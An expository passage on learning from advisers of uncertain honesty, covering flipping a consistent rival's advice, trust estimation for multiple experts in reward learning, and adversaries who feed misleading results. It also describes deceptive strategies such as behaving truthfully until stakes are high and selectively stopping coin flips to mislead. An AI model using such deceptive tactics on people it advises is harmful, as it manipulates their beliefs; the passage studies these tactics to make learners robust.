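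Suppose that, in the corridor that forks towards a prize and a pit, a friend always names the branch with the prize and a rival always names the branch with the pit. If a stranger says "go left" and the learner thinks there is an 80% chance that the stranger is a friend, the learner should think there is an 80% chance that the prize is on the left. If the chance of a friend is 50%, the advice is useless, and if it is 20%, the learner should go right. Advice from a known rival is as useful as advice from a known friend, provided the rival is consistent and there are only two branches.

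*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies this idea to learners that infer rewards from experts' judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The learner estimates how far to trust each expert and reverses an expert's judgements if the estimate is negative. In tests with three reliable experts and one adversary, a stabilised version of the method reached the correct interpretation in all 200 runs of each setting, while the standard version did so in about 16% to 39% of runs. An adversary that reversed its judgements only some of the time was harder to exploit, and the learner mostly ignored it.

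The learner can't work out which experts to trust from their judgements alone, because the judgements would fit equally well if it swapped good with bad and honest experts with dishonest ones. It needs some other information, such as knowing that most experts are honest or receiving some reward itself.

Reversing advice is also less useful when the learner has more actions to choose from. The unreliable teachers in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* sometimes deliberately recommended the action they considered worst. With four actions, a learner that recognised such advice could rule out one but would still have three to choose from. The learners in that experiment followed any advice they received.

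A learner can do badly if it assumes that an expert is acting in good faith. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) analyses a learner that treats every result an expert reports as the result of the best action. An adversary can mix genuine results with misleading ones and steer the learner towards a worse action. The learner cannot attribute the misleading results to the expert, so it changes its beliefs about the world instead. The proposed remedy is for the learner to also estimate how far to trust the expert.

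A good record is only limited evidence of good motives. If the learner initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a friend or a rival, and then receives ten correct tips, the probability that the stranger is a friend depends on how a rival would behave. It rises to 99.9% if a rival would lie half the time, but only to 74% if a rival would lie one time in ten. It stays at 50% if a rival would tell the truth until something important was at stake. In that case the learner would do better to ask what the stranger stands to gain, which is the share b.

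The teacher's sacrifice also doesn't show whether it means to help. An expert that takes an unusually long route is probably trying to influence whoever is watching, but a rival would also give up 0.09 if it gained more than that by misleading the learner.

According to the survey *Under the Influence* (2026), recent research suggests that people decide how much advice to accept much as an ideal reasoner would, by modelling the adviser's mind. But it also reports that listeners are not wary of speakers who anticipate how listeners will interpret a message. Such speakers can mislead learners that draw conclusions from a teacher's decision to stop. For example, a rival who understands these learners can flip a fair coin until it lands heads twice in a row, show them only those two real flips, and stop. The learners then conclude that the coin always lands heads.
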